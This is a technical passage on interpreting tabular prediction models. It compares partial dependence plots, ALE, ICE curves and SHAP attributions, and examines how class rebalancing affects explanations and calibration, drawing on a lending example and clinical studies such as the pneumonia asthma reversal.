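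A PDP is the easiest plot to read when features are only weakly correlated, because its height is an average prediction that the lender can compare with its 20% cut-off. An ALE curve is more reliable when correlations are strong, but it shows only changes in the prediction. ICE curves are better when a feature may affect predictions differently from person to person, although they extrapolate as much as a PDP does.

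ALE doesn't solve the problem of averaging. In the group-aware model, income has only two values, so an ALE curve over all borrowers would have a single step and rise by the same 19 points as the PDP. The analyst would still have to draw a curve for each group.

When two features interact strongly, the PDP and ALE curve for either one may not mean much. Apley considers a model that multiplies two features, x₁ and x₂, which each have mean zero and variance one and have correlation ρ. The PDP for x₁ is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1), which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. Apley calls the debate over which is better "largely academic" and advises looking at the two features together.

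Any plot the analyst uses should show where the data are. Friedman's plots have marks along the bottom that divide the records into tenths. These marks reveal values that are rare overall, but not rare combinations of values. For example, only 100 of the lender's 7,700 loans to people with regular income went to seasonal workers.

Goldstein and colleagues mark each ICE curve at the record's actual value, so any stretch of curves without marks is extrapolation. In one of their simulations, no record had positive values of both features, but a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) still produced curves that rose steadily through the empty region. In a model of wine quality, the predicted score for many low-alcohol wines also began to rise again at high pH, where there were no such wines. The model had probably carried over the upward trend from wines with more alcohol.

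### Reversals and missing treatment

The best-known example of a suspicious curve is the asthma case mentioned earlier. It comes from a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), one system that produced readable rules learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

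Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment cut their risk below that of other patients. The training data therefore contained few asthmatic patients who had received ordinary care, the cases that mattered for deciding whom to send home. A model that relied on asthmatic patients' lower recorded risk could have denied hospital care to people who badly needed it.

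The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and the team assumed they had learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected them for asthma but had no way to find out what other dangerous patterns they contained, so it chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but easy to inspect.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a more flexible model and the records of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. Their model has the form

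log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature and each fⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of features. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUROC of 0.858 against 0.846. Its term for asthma again lowered the risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect the same cause, that these patients receive earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the rule-based system of the 1990s had not revealed the problem with chest pain.

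The published curve is a term in an additive model that anyone can read, although Padmanabhan and colleagues describe the model as a black box. The term is part of the model's formula, whereas a PDP averages predictions over altered records. If a model contains only single-feature terms, a feature's PDP on the log-odds scale has the same shape as its term. In a complex model, asthma might lower the predicted risk for some patients and raise it for others, and a PDP could hide both effects. The case is good evidence that an informed reader can spot a dangerous pattern in a curve, but it doesn't show how often PDPs of black-box models would reveal one.

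Additive models also make such patterns easy to remove. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers worked with a physician to delete the effect of asthma from the same pneumonia model. The edited model treats asthmatic patients like otherwise similar patients without asthma. This may still underestimate their risk, since Caruana and colleagues say that asthmatic patients who aren't hospitalised have a much higher risk.

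The reversal also persists in newer analyses. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to pneumonia records from 1989 and found that a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%. That would lower a predicted risk of 10% to about 8%. A history of chest pain reduced the odds by more than 30%.

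### Jumps and plateaus

Lengerich and colleagues also look for sudden jumps in risk. Untreated risk usually changes smoothly with a measurement such as blood pressure, so a jump at a round number suggests that doctors start a treatment there. In intensive care records covering three decades, the risk of death rose with blood sodium up to 150 units, then began to fall. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the most recent records, the researchers confirmed that doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium, which supports the idea that treatment lowered their risk.

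Such jumps can also differ between groups. In the pneumonia data, the risk linked to blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, rose rapidly until the nitrogen level reached 40, then flattened. This pattern was stronger in men, while women's risk rose continuously from 30 to 50. The researchers suggest that doctors applied a fixed treatment threshold more strictly to men. If so, a model trained on these records would learn a difference in care as a difference in biology.

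A plot alone doesn't show what caused a jump. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports small drops in the risk of death just above blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225 and attributes them to treatment. But the paper also warns that such plots don't show why a model learned a shape, or what would happen if someone changed a patient's blood pressure. Models built from decision trees produce steps even where the true effect is smooth, so a small jump may only reflect the type of model.

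Jumps and plateaus need a different reading where records are scarce. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, the curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patients had a recorded rate in that range, so the model had nothing to learn from. The flat curve therefore doesn't show that differences in this range don't matter. For 91% of patients, the records gave a heart rate of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

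The same model predicted a lower risk for patients over 100. Perhaps people who live that long are unusually robust, but few patients reach that age. The physicians who examined the curve saw no strong evidence for the drop and feared that it would deprive very old patients of care.

### Implausible curves where data are plentiful

Sparse data can't explain every odd shape in a partial dependence plot. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 68,345 records of men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. The model used 23 features and reached an AUROC of 0.77 on separate test records.

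The researchers surveyed five clinicians about which features should affect survival in only one direction. They settled on nine, including age, the original tumour's stage, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen and a grade for how abnormal the cancer cells look. As any of these rises, predicted survival should fall or stay the same. The researchers show PDPs for the last three, and all three rise and fall, sometimes erratically. The implausible stretches appear both where the training data are dense and where they are sparse.

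Vallon and colleagues then retrained the model with a constraint that stopped predicted survival from rising with any of the nine features. The new curves matched the clinicians' expectations, and the AUROC was again 0.77. The researchers offer underspecification as one explanation, meaning that many models fit the data about equally well and training produces one of them for reasons unrelated to medicine. Consistent with this, a neural network trained on the same data gave a differently shaped curve for tumour stage. Another possible cause is noise in the records, which flexible models can learn even from large datasets.

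An auditor can use this to narrow down the cause of a strange curve. If accuracy doesn't fall when the developer imposes the expected direction, the data gave little support to the strange shape. If accuracy falls, the pattern is probably in the records, and the auditor should ask how it got there. Vallon and colleagues found that constraints that contradicted the clinicians did harm performance. The asthma pattern was in the pneumonia records, so by this reasoning a constraint against it should have made the model look slightly worse on test records from the same hospitals, even though it would have made the model safer. The check is weak for rare groups, because a change that affects few patients barely changes the AUROC.

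Part of the erratic behaviour may come from extrapolation. The model's inputs included the stage of the original tumour and an overall cancer stage, which doctors determine partly from the tumour's stage. The PDP changes the tumour's stage in every record but leaves the overall stage unchanged, so the two stages are inconsistent in some records. An ALE plot would use fewer such records.

### How certain a curve is

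PDPs are often drawn as a single line, which doesn't show how much the curve would change if the developer collected new data and retrained the model. Some error bars don't show this either. Vallon and colleagues draw bars of two standard errors around each average, based on how much a single trained model's predictions vary among patients. For the pooled lending model, such bars would have zero width, because everyone with the same type of income gets the same prediction. But the 26.5% is an estimate from 2,300 loans, with a standard error of about 0.9 points.

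To measure this uncertainty, the analyst can repeatedly resample the training records with replacement, retrain the model and redraw the curve. Caruana and colleagues did this 100 times and used the standard deviation of the curves for their error bars. They deliberately chose this cautious measure because this kind of resampling tends to understate how much complex models vary. *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) develops statistical inference based on ALE.

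Each group's curve needs its own interval. In the group-aware model, irregular income raises the overall PDP by 19 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 points on either side. The curve for group B is flat, but its interval is about 7 points on either side because only 100 seasonal workers have regular income. A retrained model could easily show irregular income raising or lowering seasonal workers' risk by 5 points, even if the borrowers had not changed.

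Differences between ICE curves can also arise by chance. Goldstein and colleagues test for this by simulating 19 datasets in which the feature has the same effect on every observation. They train a model on each one, plot its ICE curves, and hide the real plot among the 19 simulated ones. If the effect were the same for every observation, a viewer would pick out the real plot only one time in 20. In the depression trial, the real plot was easy to identify. For the effect of pH on wine quality, it was easy to confuse with one of the simulated plots, so the evidence of an interaction was much weaker.

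A curve can have narrow intervals and still be wrong. If the lender retrained the pooled model on many samples of its own loans, 95% of the predictions for irregular income would fall between about 24.7% and 28.3%. The true rate for seasonal workers is 10%, far below that range. Every sample would contain roughly the same mix of borrowers and lack the same feature, so every retrained model would repeat the error.

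## Reading attributions and partial dependence plots together

Under the group-aware model, a seasonal worker's predicted risk is 10% whether their income is regular or irregular. Yet the PDP for income rises from 10% to 29%, and SHAP attributes +7.6 points of this worker's prediction to irregular income, because both calculations also average over borrowers in group A. An auditor who compares the PDP with the SHAP attributions can tell when an average combines people for whom a feature has different effects.

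### Main effects and interactions

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, show how the two views are related. They write the model as a sum of components. With two features, the sum is

f(x₁, x₂) = m₀ + m₁(x₁) + m₂(x₂) + m₁₂(x₁, x₂).

Here m₀ is the average prediction, m₁ and m₂ are the main effects of the two features, and m₁₂ is their interaction. A model with more features has a component for each subset of its features.

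Many different sums would give the same predictions, because an analyst could move part of a main effect into the interaction. Hiabu and colleagues settle the matter with a rule. To get the component for a set of features, they hold those features fixed, average the model's predictions over the other features, and subtract all the smaller components. For a single feature, that average is the PDP, so

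- PDP of feature k = m₀ + mₖ
- marginal SHAP value of feature k = mₖ + ½ of each two-way interaction that includes k + ⅓ of each three-way interaction, and so on.

For the seasonal worker with irregular income, the components are:

| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | | 13.8% |
| Main effect of irregular income | 29 − 13.8 | +15.2 points |
| Main effect of group B | 10 − 13.8 | −3.8 points |
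| Interaction | 10 − 13.8 − 15.2 + 3.8 | −15.2 points |
| Prediction | | 10% |

The interaction exactly cancels the main effect of income. SHAP gives each feature half of the interaction, which leaves +7.6 points for income and −11.4 for the group. The PDP excludes the interaction, and an ICE curve includes all of it. With only two features, a change in the SHAP value is therefore always halfway between the changes in the PDP and the person's ICE curve. When a seasonal worker's income goes from regular to irregular, the PDP rises by 19 points, the ICE curve stays flat, and the SHAP value rises by 9.5.

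Hiabu and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, in which a feature affects the prediction but has a SHAP value of zero. Their model is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and its features have mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.3. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 and half of the interaction is −0.7 + 0.3 = −0.4. The SHAP value of x₁ is the sum of these, which is zero. The PDP rises by one for each unit of x₁. Raising x₁ by one unit for this person would lower the prediction by 0.4, which neither the SHAP value nor the PDP shows.

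SHAP can make such errors even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) prove this in *Regional Explanations* for models that apply different linear rules in different regions of the data, where SHAP can credit a feature that the rule for a person's own region ignores. They report that LIME has the same weakness. In their main example, the false credit grows with the share of the data in the other region, so the problem is worst for rare groups.

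The full decomposition has a component for every set of features, so the number of components doubles with each added feature. Hiabu and colleagues' software computes the components exactly for ensembles of small decision trees, where most are zero. Analysts can also compute only the main effects and two-way interactions, which reproduced more than 80% of the variation in each model's predictions in the experiments in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026).

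A high figure of this kind doesn't rule out large errors for a rare group, though. In the group-aware model, the average and the two main effects alone reproduce 84% of the variation. But for a seasonal worker with irregular income, they add up to 25.2%, while the model predicts 10%.

### Laying the plot over the attributions

An auditor can look for interactions without computing every component:

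1. Compute marginal SHAP values for a sample that includes enough people from each group.
2. Plot each person's attribution for a feature against their value of that feature.
3. Draw the feature's PDP over the points, after subtracting the average prediction so that both start from the same reference.
4. Look for values where the points spread out vertically.
5. Colour the points by group, and then by other features.
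6. Where the colours separate, split the data and repeat both calculations in each part.

The *scatter plot* guide in SHAP's documentation illustrates the middle steps with a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. People of the same age have different attributions for age, so age must interact with another feature. Without interactions, all the points would lie on the PDP. Colouring the points by education suggests that education is one such feature, because 20-year-olds with more education get lower attributions for age.

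The lender's plot for income has only two positions on the horizontal axis:

| Group-aware model | Regular income | Irregular income |
|---|---|---|
| PDP minus the average prediction | −3.8 points | +15.2 points |
| SHAP value, group A | −4.2 points | +15.3 points |
| SHAP value, group B | −1.9 points | +7.6 points |

Group A's dots are almost on the line, because group A largely determines where the line is. Group B's dot for irregular income is 7.6 points below it. An auditor who sampled at random and didn't colour the dots by group would see only a few like it and could easily dismiss them as outliers.

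*midr* (2025) describes another way to compare the two views, by averaging the SHAP values at each value of the feature to produce a smoothed curve. For the lender, the average for everyone with irregular income is +14.0 points, only 1.2 below the PDP. The individual points are more informative here because group A dominates the smoothed curve as well as the PDP.

Some features have a flat PDP and widely spread attributions. In a model of bicycle rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found that whether a day was a working day had no main effect but changed the effect of the hour. On working days, more people rented bicycles in the morning and fewer around noon. A protected feature such as race or sex could act the same way.

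### What agreement and disagreement indicate

When an attribution and a partial dependence plot disagree, the cause is clear if both fill in unknown features from the same distribution. In *GRANITE* (2026), Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues prove that any difference between two such explanations comes from feature interactions. If the explanations use different distributions, correlated features can also cause a difference.

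The pooled model, which has no interactions, shows how this can mislead. Marginal SHAP gives everyone with irregular income +12.7 points, but conditional SHAP gives +13.0 points to those in group A and +8.0 to those in group B. An auditor who plotted the conditional values would see them separate by group and might conclude that the model treats seasonal workers' incomes differently, although it has no input that identifies those workers.

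TreeSHAP's default setting can cause a similar problem. According to *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the values it produces may not converge to the true SHAP values, no matter how much data the auditor has. To compare attributions with a PDP, the auditor should choose the TreeSHAP option that uses background data and compute the PDP from the same records.

The attributions and partial dependence plots must also use the same scale. A feature that always adds the same amount to the log-odds has no interactions on that scale, but its attributions would vary on the probability scale. The log-odds scale is therefore better for finding interactions in a model that sums evidence in log-odds.

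If the points lie on the PDP, the feature has the same effect on everyone in the sample, so the PDP describes both individuals and the average. That effect can still be wrong. As with ICE curves, the attributions and the PDP agree perfectly for the pooled model and disagree for the more accurate group-aware one.

Agreement between these two methods is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) points out that PDPs and marginal SHAP use the same decomposition. Extrapolation can therefore distort both, and an ALE plot is a useful third check.

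*XALIGN* (2026) compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data. All three methods showed similar patterns for loan duration, credit amount and the status of the applicant's current account. The paper treats this as evidence that the patterns are not artefacts of one technique, but not as proof that they are correct. LIME's agreement with the other two methods is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other, because TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.

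### Splitting the data into regions

When the points separate, a single curve no longer describes the feature well. A regional effect is a curve computed only from the records in one part of the data, such as one group or one age range. The auditor can choose the parts or let an algorithm search for them.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, propose a search called GADGET. When used with PDPs, it subtracts each ICE curve's own average, so that only differences in shape remain. It then measures how far the curves are from their mean:

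R = Σᵥ Σᵢ [ hᵢ(v) − h̄(v) ]²,

where hᵢ(v) is the adjusted curve of record i at value v and h̄(v) is the mean of those curves. The algorithm tries many ways to divide the records in two and picks the one with the lowest total R. It then divides each part again, until further splits bring little improvement or the parts become too small.

In one simulation, the outcome rose by 3 for each unit of a feature when a second feature was positive, and fell by 3 otherwise. GADGET split the data on the second feature at −0.003, almost exactly the true boundary of zero. The split removed about 98% of the variation between the curves.

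GADGET also works with SHAP values, but the analyst should recompute them within each part. If the lender just sorted the existing attributions by group, seasonal workers with irregular income would still have +7.6 points. With only group B as the background, their attribution is zero and the PDP is flat at 10%. In group A, both views give +16 points for irregular income and −4 for regular, relative to an average of 14%. The two views now agree and describe each group correctly.

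Recomputing SHAP values matters more when several features interact, because each feature then gets a smaller share of the interaction. In a simulation with five true regions, GADGET typically found all five with recomputed values, but only two without recomputing.

A few splits are often enough to remove most of the disagreement between ICE curves and PDPs. In GRANITE's tests on bicycle rentals, one split reduced it to between 26% and 30% of its original level, and three rounds of splitting reduced it to 3% or 4%. The method works best when effects change abruptly. If an effect changes gradually with age, for example, the method may need so many regions that the result is hard to read.

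Regional effects can also show where a disparity is concentrated. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues trained a model to reproduce the high and low risk ratings that COMPAS gave to 3,373 defendants. Overall, the PDPs showed a slightly higher risk for African-American defendants than for white defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET divided the defendants by age and then by number of prior crimes. The differences by ethnicity and sex were larger for people over 32 with many prior crimes and people under 32 with few. They were small in the other two groups.

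An auditor can use this finding to decide which defendants to look at first. It doesn't establish that their ratings were wrong, because the model was trained on the ratings and not on who reoffended. The model also imitates COMPAS and may differ from the commercial system.

One weakness of an automatic search on skewed data is that a rare group contributes little to R. If a share p of the records has one curve and the rest have another, the variation between them is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.0475 for a group with 5% of the records and 0.25 for a group with half, so an equally strong interaction counts about five times as much in the larger group. The search may use up its few splits before it reaches the rare group. Limits on sample size make this worse. GRANITE's memory use grows with the square of the number of records, so its tests used 1,000 records. A sample of that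 size from the lender would include only about ten seasonal workers with regular income.

The search may also split on a feature that is merely correlated with the real cause. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues simulated a near-copy of a feature involved in an interaction, and GADGET sometimes split on the copy. They reduce this risk with a test that shuffles the outcomes, retrains the model and measures how much variation between curves arises by chance. In their simulation, the test correctly excluded the copy. An auditor who already suspects a problem with one group should split by that group first, then use the search to look for others.

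Splits found by a search may also change when the developer retrains the model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds models out of regional curves and tests how stable the splits are. For each of 24 datasets, five versions of the model were trained on overlapping data. In 71% of cases, all five versions used the same set of features to divide a given feature's curves, including cases where none of them found a split.

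The paper also tested whether people can read such curves. Twenty-five participants answered 54% of questions correctly with separate curves for each region, and 34% with a main curve and heat maps of the interactions. The study was small and didn't vary the order of the two formats, but it supports showing an audience one curve per group.

### Removing the components of a protected feature

Hiabu and colleagues also use the decomposition to remove a protected feature from a model without retraining it. They delete the feature's main effect and every interaction that includes it. This gives the same result as averaging the model's predictions over the protected feature while keeping each person's other features unchanged.

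One test of this uses simulated salaries. Men work 40 hours a week on average and women 30, and each hour adds one unit to a person's salary. Men also receive 20 extra units for being men. The median predicted salary was 29.79 units higher for men. Retraining the model without sex left the gap at 29.79, because working hours revealed each person's sex. Removing the components reduced it to 10.57, close to the 10 units due to the difference in hours. On real income data, the gap in predictions fell from 0.13 to 0.07 with retraining and to 0.05 with removal.

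The method assumes that sex can affect working hours and salary, and that hours can affect salary, but that nothing in the model affects sex and no hidden factor affects both hours and salary. Under these conditions, the new prediction estimates what the average salary would be if everyone worked a given number of hours. Hiabu and colleagues think this causal structure is realistic in many fairness problems, but they acknowledge that the true structure is generally unknown, as it was for the real income data.

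The developer must also decide which effects are unfair. In the simulation, the researchers treat the 20-unit bonus as discrimination and the difference due to hours as legitimate. Someone who thinks that women work fewer paid hours because of unequal care duties might consider that difference unfair too.

Even if the causal assumption holds, removing the group feature can make predictions worse. If the lender removes it from the group-aware model, only the average prediction and the main effect of income remain. Everyone with irregular income then gets a prediction of 29%, the value on the PDP. For seasonal workers, that is 19 points too high, a larger error than the pooled model's 16.5 points. The group feature had been correcting the predictions, and without it the model again applies group A's pattern to everyone. The average predicted risk for seasonal workers rises from 10% to 25.2%.

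## Retraining on rebalanced data to test the cause

Attributions and partial dependence plots describe a finished model, so they can't show what it would have learned from different data. To find out, a developer can change the composition of the training data, retrain, and compare the two models. If an error shrinks or changes direction when only the mix of records has changed, the mix helped to cause it. Ceccon and colleagues instead made the data worse, by removing groups or corrupting labels, and measured the damage.

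Everything except the training mix has to stay the same, including the features, the algorithm and its settings, the test records, the SHAP background data and the records used to compute each partial dependence plot.

### Equal groups in the lending data

The lender can give its two groups equal weight by discarding 9,000 of the 9,500 loans to group A, or by keeping every loan and counting each group B loan 19 times. Irregular income is four times as common in group B, so after rebalancing, group B makes up 80% of the borrowers with irregular income. The pooled model's prediction for these borrowers becomes 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%.

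| Training data | Pooled prediction for irregular income | Error for group A | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 26.5% | −3.5 points | +16.5 points |
| Equal group sizes | 14% | −16 points | +4 points |
| Equal numbers with irregular income | 20% | −10 points | +10 points |

The fall from 26.5% to 14% confirms that the mix of groups set the height of the curve. But the two errors are 20 points apart in every row, because the true rates are 20 points apart and the model still can't distinguish the groups. Rebalancing only moves the error from seasonal workers to group A. On the original 10,000 loans, the part of the squared error that comes from wrong probabilities nearly quadruples, because group A has 1,900 borrowers with irregular income and group B has only 400.

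The retrained model is now miscalibrated for both groups. Its average prediction is 10.8% for group A, whose true rate is 14%, and 13.2% for group B, whose true rate is 10%. Comparing error rates would not reveal this, because at a cut-off of 20% the model approves everyone, so both groups have a false positive rate of 0% and a false negative rate of 100%.

The group-aware model makes the same predictions after retraining on equal groups. But if the analyst also computed the explanations from the rebalanced records, the model's PDP value for irregular income would drop from 29% to 20% and its SHAP values would shift too, even though only the reference data had changed.

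The training data can still be biased even if rebalancing doesn't change the prediction. The biased labels described earlier gave both groups the same recorded default rate for irregular income, so the pooled model would make the same wrong prediction under any mix of the groups.

### Lung cancer and three explanation methods

Developers rebalance outcomes more often than groups. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, tested how this affects LIME, SHAP and PDPs. They used British primary care records from 2014 to 2020 for about 1.4 million patients, of whom 8,412 (0.6%) had lung cancer. They trained a random forest, a neural network and XGBoost on 27 features, such as age, smoking and recent symptoms. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

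Every training sample contained 13,460 patients, but the share with cancer varied from 50% down to the original 0.6%. For the same 100 test patients, the researchers listed the ten features with the largest attributions under each model and compared each list with the one from the balanced model, using two measures. The Jaccard index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Rank agreement divides by the same number but counts only features in the same position on both lists. For example, the lists a, b, c, d, e and a, f, g, d, e share three features out of seven, all in the same positions, so both measures equal 3/7.

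For both LIME and SHAP, agreement with the balanced model declined as cancer cases became rarer. At the original ratio, rank agreement was below 10% for all three kinds of model, so on average fewer than two features kept their rank. The decline was about the same for patients with and without cancer.

The attributions also shrank. For one patient with cancer, LIME's coefficient for age in the XGBoost model fell from 0.15 to 0.01, and the SHAP value for smoking fell from 0.16 to 0.05.

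The effect of rebalancing on the PDPs varied by model. In the XGBoost model trained on imbalanced data, predicted risk moved up and down erratically with age, but after rebalancing it rose steadily, as it does in national statistics. The neural network's age curve stayed close to a straight line, while its smoking curve became bell-shaped, with the highest predicted risk for former heavy smokers instead of current ones. The random forest's plots kept roughly the same pattern.

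Rai and colleagues conclude that class imbalance makes explanations less reliable, and they recommend balanced models as a reference for judging them.

### What else changed between the samples

Because the samples were all the same size, those with a lower share of cancer also contained fewer cancer patients:

| Share with cancer | Patients with cancer | Cancer patients per feature |
|---|---|---|
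| 50% | 6,730 | 249 |
| 20% | 2,692 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,346 | 50 |
| 5% | 673 | 25 |
| 1% | 135 | 5 |
| 0.6% (original) | 82 | 3 |

At the original ratio, the models had to learn the role of 27 features from 82 cancer cases. Smoking alone has nine categories, which leaves about nine cases per category on average, so a bell-shaped smoking plot could easily arise by chance. The comparison can't show whether the explanations changed because cancer cases were a small share of the training data or because there were so few of them.

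Two more models would separate these causes:

| | 50% with cancer | 0.6% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 82 cases | 164 patients, not tested | 13,460 patients, tested |
| 6,730 cases | 13,460 patients, the reference | 1,118,785 patients, not tested |

The bottom right cell is the full training set, which a hospital or developer with these records would probably use. It has the same imbalance as the tested sample but 82 times as many cases.

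The models' accuracy suggests that the shortage of cases mattered. The AUROC of XGBoost and the neural network began to fall when cancer cases made up 5% of the sample and fell further at the original ratio. A change in the class ratio alone needn't lower AUROC. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and changed only the balance of outcomes. The median change in AUROC was 0.01 or less for each of three balancing methods.

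The study also doesn't report how closely two balanced models agree. The researchers could have drawn a second set of 6,730 patients without cancer from the 1.1 million, trained another balanced model, and compared its explanations with those of the first. If the rank agreement between those two models were 90%, a figure below 10% would be striking, but if it were 20%, most of the disagreement would come from retraining itself. The significance tests don't distinguish between these cases, because a model agrees perfectly with itself and almost any other model will fall significantly short of that.

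Rank agreement is also a strict measure. If the tenth feature moved to the top and the other nine each slid down one place, the two lists would contain the same ten features but have a rank agreement of zero. Two random orderings of 27 features would have an average rank agreement of about 2%.

### The effect of the base rate alone

Even with unlimited data, a model trained on 0.6% cancer cases would give smaller probabilities than one trained on 50%. For a model that has learned the correct probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

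p(x) / (1 − p(x)) = [ P(x | cancer) / P(x | no cancer) ] × [ π / (1 − π) ],

where p(x) is the predicted risk for a patient with features x and π is the share of cancer cases in the training data. Random undersampling, which discards majority cases at random, changes π but leaves the first bracket alone. Going from 50% to 0.6% therefore multiplies everyone's odds by 0.006/0.994, or about 1/166. On the log-odds scale, it subtracts 5.1 from every prediction.

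A predicted risk of 0.40 becomes 0.004, and 0.60 becomes 0.009. A curve that rose by 20 percentage points now rises by half a point, although the model has learned the same thing about the feature. The relative rise is larger, with the highest risk now 2.2 times the lowest instead of 1.5 times.

This conversion works for individual predictions but not for a PDP, which averages them. If half the patients have a predicted risk of 0.30 and half have 0.90, the average is 0.60, which converts to 0.009. Converting each risk first gives an average of 0.027, three times as high. To compare two curves, an analyst should therefore convert every prediction before averaging. The balanced XGBoost model's age curve peaked near 0.6 and the imbalanced model's peaked slightly above 0.015, but the difference in base rates alone could explain that gap.

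It could also produce the fall in LIME's coefficient from 0.15 to 0.01. A small change in log-odds changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times that amount. For a patient with a risk of 70% under the balanced model, this factor drops from 0.21 to 0.014 after the conversion, the same 15-fold fall as in the coefficient. The SHAP value for smoking fell only about threefold, to 0.05. This was still eight times the prevalence of lung cancer, so the model still relied on smoking.

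On the log-odds scale, the shift wouldn't alter the attributions, because it lowers the prediction and the reference by the same amount. On the probability scale, it can swap the ranks of features whose attributions are close, but a steadily rising ICE curve would still rise. So if risk rises with age for every patient in the balanced model, the base rate can't explain the erratic age curve, and the shortage of cases is a simpler explanation.

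Rai and colleagues instead argue that SHAP values change because imbalance alters the distribution that SHAP averages over. This explanation applies only if the analyst changes the background data along with the model. For LIME, they argue that most altered copies of a patient get a prediction of zero, so the linear model describes the majority class. But LIME usually fits probabilities, and if all of them shrank in proportion, the coefficients would shrink too but keep their order.

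### Resampling and calibration

Andersen and colleagues report each model's calibration intercept, which is zero when predicted risks are right on average and negative when the risks are too high. Their results therefore provide a test of the formula, which implies that balancing a dataset in which a share π has the outcome should shift the intercept by about −ln[(1 − π)/π].

The researchers tried three ways of balancing the training data: random undersampling, random oversampling, which copies minority cases, and SMOTE, which invents them. SMOTE picks a minority case xᵢ and one of its nearest minority neighbours xⱼ, then places a new case at a random point between them:

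x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

Four of their models show how well the formula works:

| Outcome and model | Share with outcome | Expected shift | Original data | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
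| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −0.09 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

With undersampling, the intercepts are close to the expected values in all four rows. With the other two methods, they follow the formula for logistic regression but can fall far short of it for boosted trees, perhaps because a flexible model can fit the copied or invented cases closely without raising its predictions for everyone else. The formula doesn't fit every model in the study. One model of cardiovascular death already had an intercept of −3.30 on the original data, and balancing barely changed it.

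Balancing outcomes is expected to make a model overestimate risks. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, found that it did so in logistic regression without improving AUROC, and that the overestimation was worse for rarer outcomes. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed later studies and reached a similar view. In their own benchmark, moving the decision threshold balanced the two classes' detection rates better than SMOTE did, without changing the probabilities.

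If the lender balanced defaults and repayments in the training data, the pooled model would predict a default risk of 69% for irregular income and 41% for regular income. Both are above the 20% cut-off, so the lender would refuse everyone. The difference between the two predictions would stay the same in log-odds, so seasonal workers would be no better off relative to other borrowers.

A developer can reverse the shift with a formula that Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tests:

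p_corrected = p × r / [ p × r + (1 − p) × s ],

where r is the true share of positive cases divided by their share in the training data, and s is the same ratio for negative cases. For the lender, it turns 69% back into 26.5%. The formula assumes that balancing changed only the class shares. SMOTE also changes what a typical minority case looks like, which may be why the correction failed there. The calibration error, an average gap between predicted and observed rates, went from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a rising curve from predictions to outcomes on held-out records cut it to 0.026.

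The developer should also set the test records aside before rebalancing. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications resample the whole dataset before splitting it, which lets invented cases based on test records into the training data. A retraining test done in that order would make the rebalanced model look better than it is.

### Curves and rankings after resampling

Stańdo, Cavus and Biecek (2023), in *The Effect of Balancing Methods on Model Behavior in Imbalanced Classification Problems*, measured how much balancing the training data changes a model's feature-effect curves. They used six balancing methods and three kinds of model on 21 datasets, which had between 1.5 and 130 majority cases for each minority case. They drew PDPs and ALE curves before and after balancing, using the same unbalanced test records both times.

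Their measure, SDD, is the standard deviation of the vertical distance between two curves across the feature's range. It is zero for identical or parallel curves, because the researchers wanted to detect changes in shape and ignore changes in height. If one curve rises from 0 to 1 and another falls from 1 to 0, their SDD is about 0.58.

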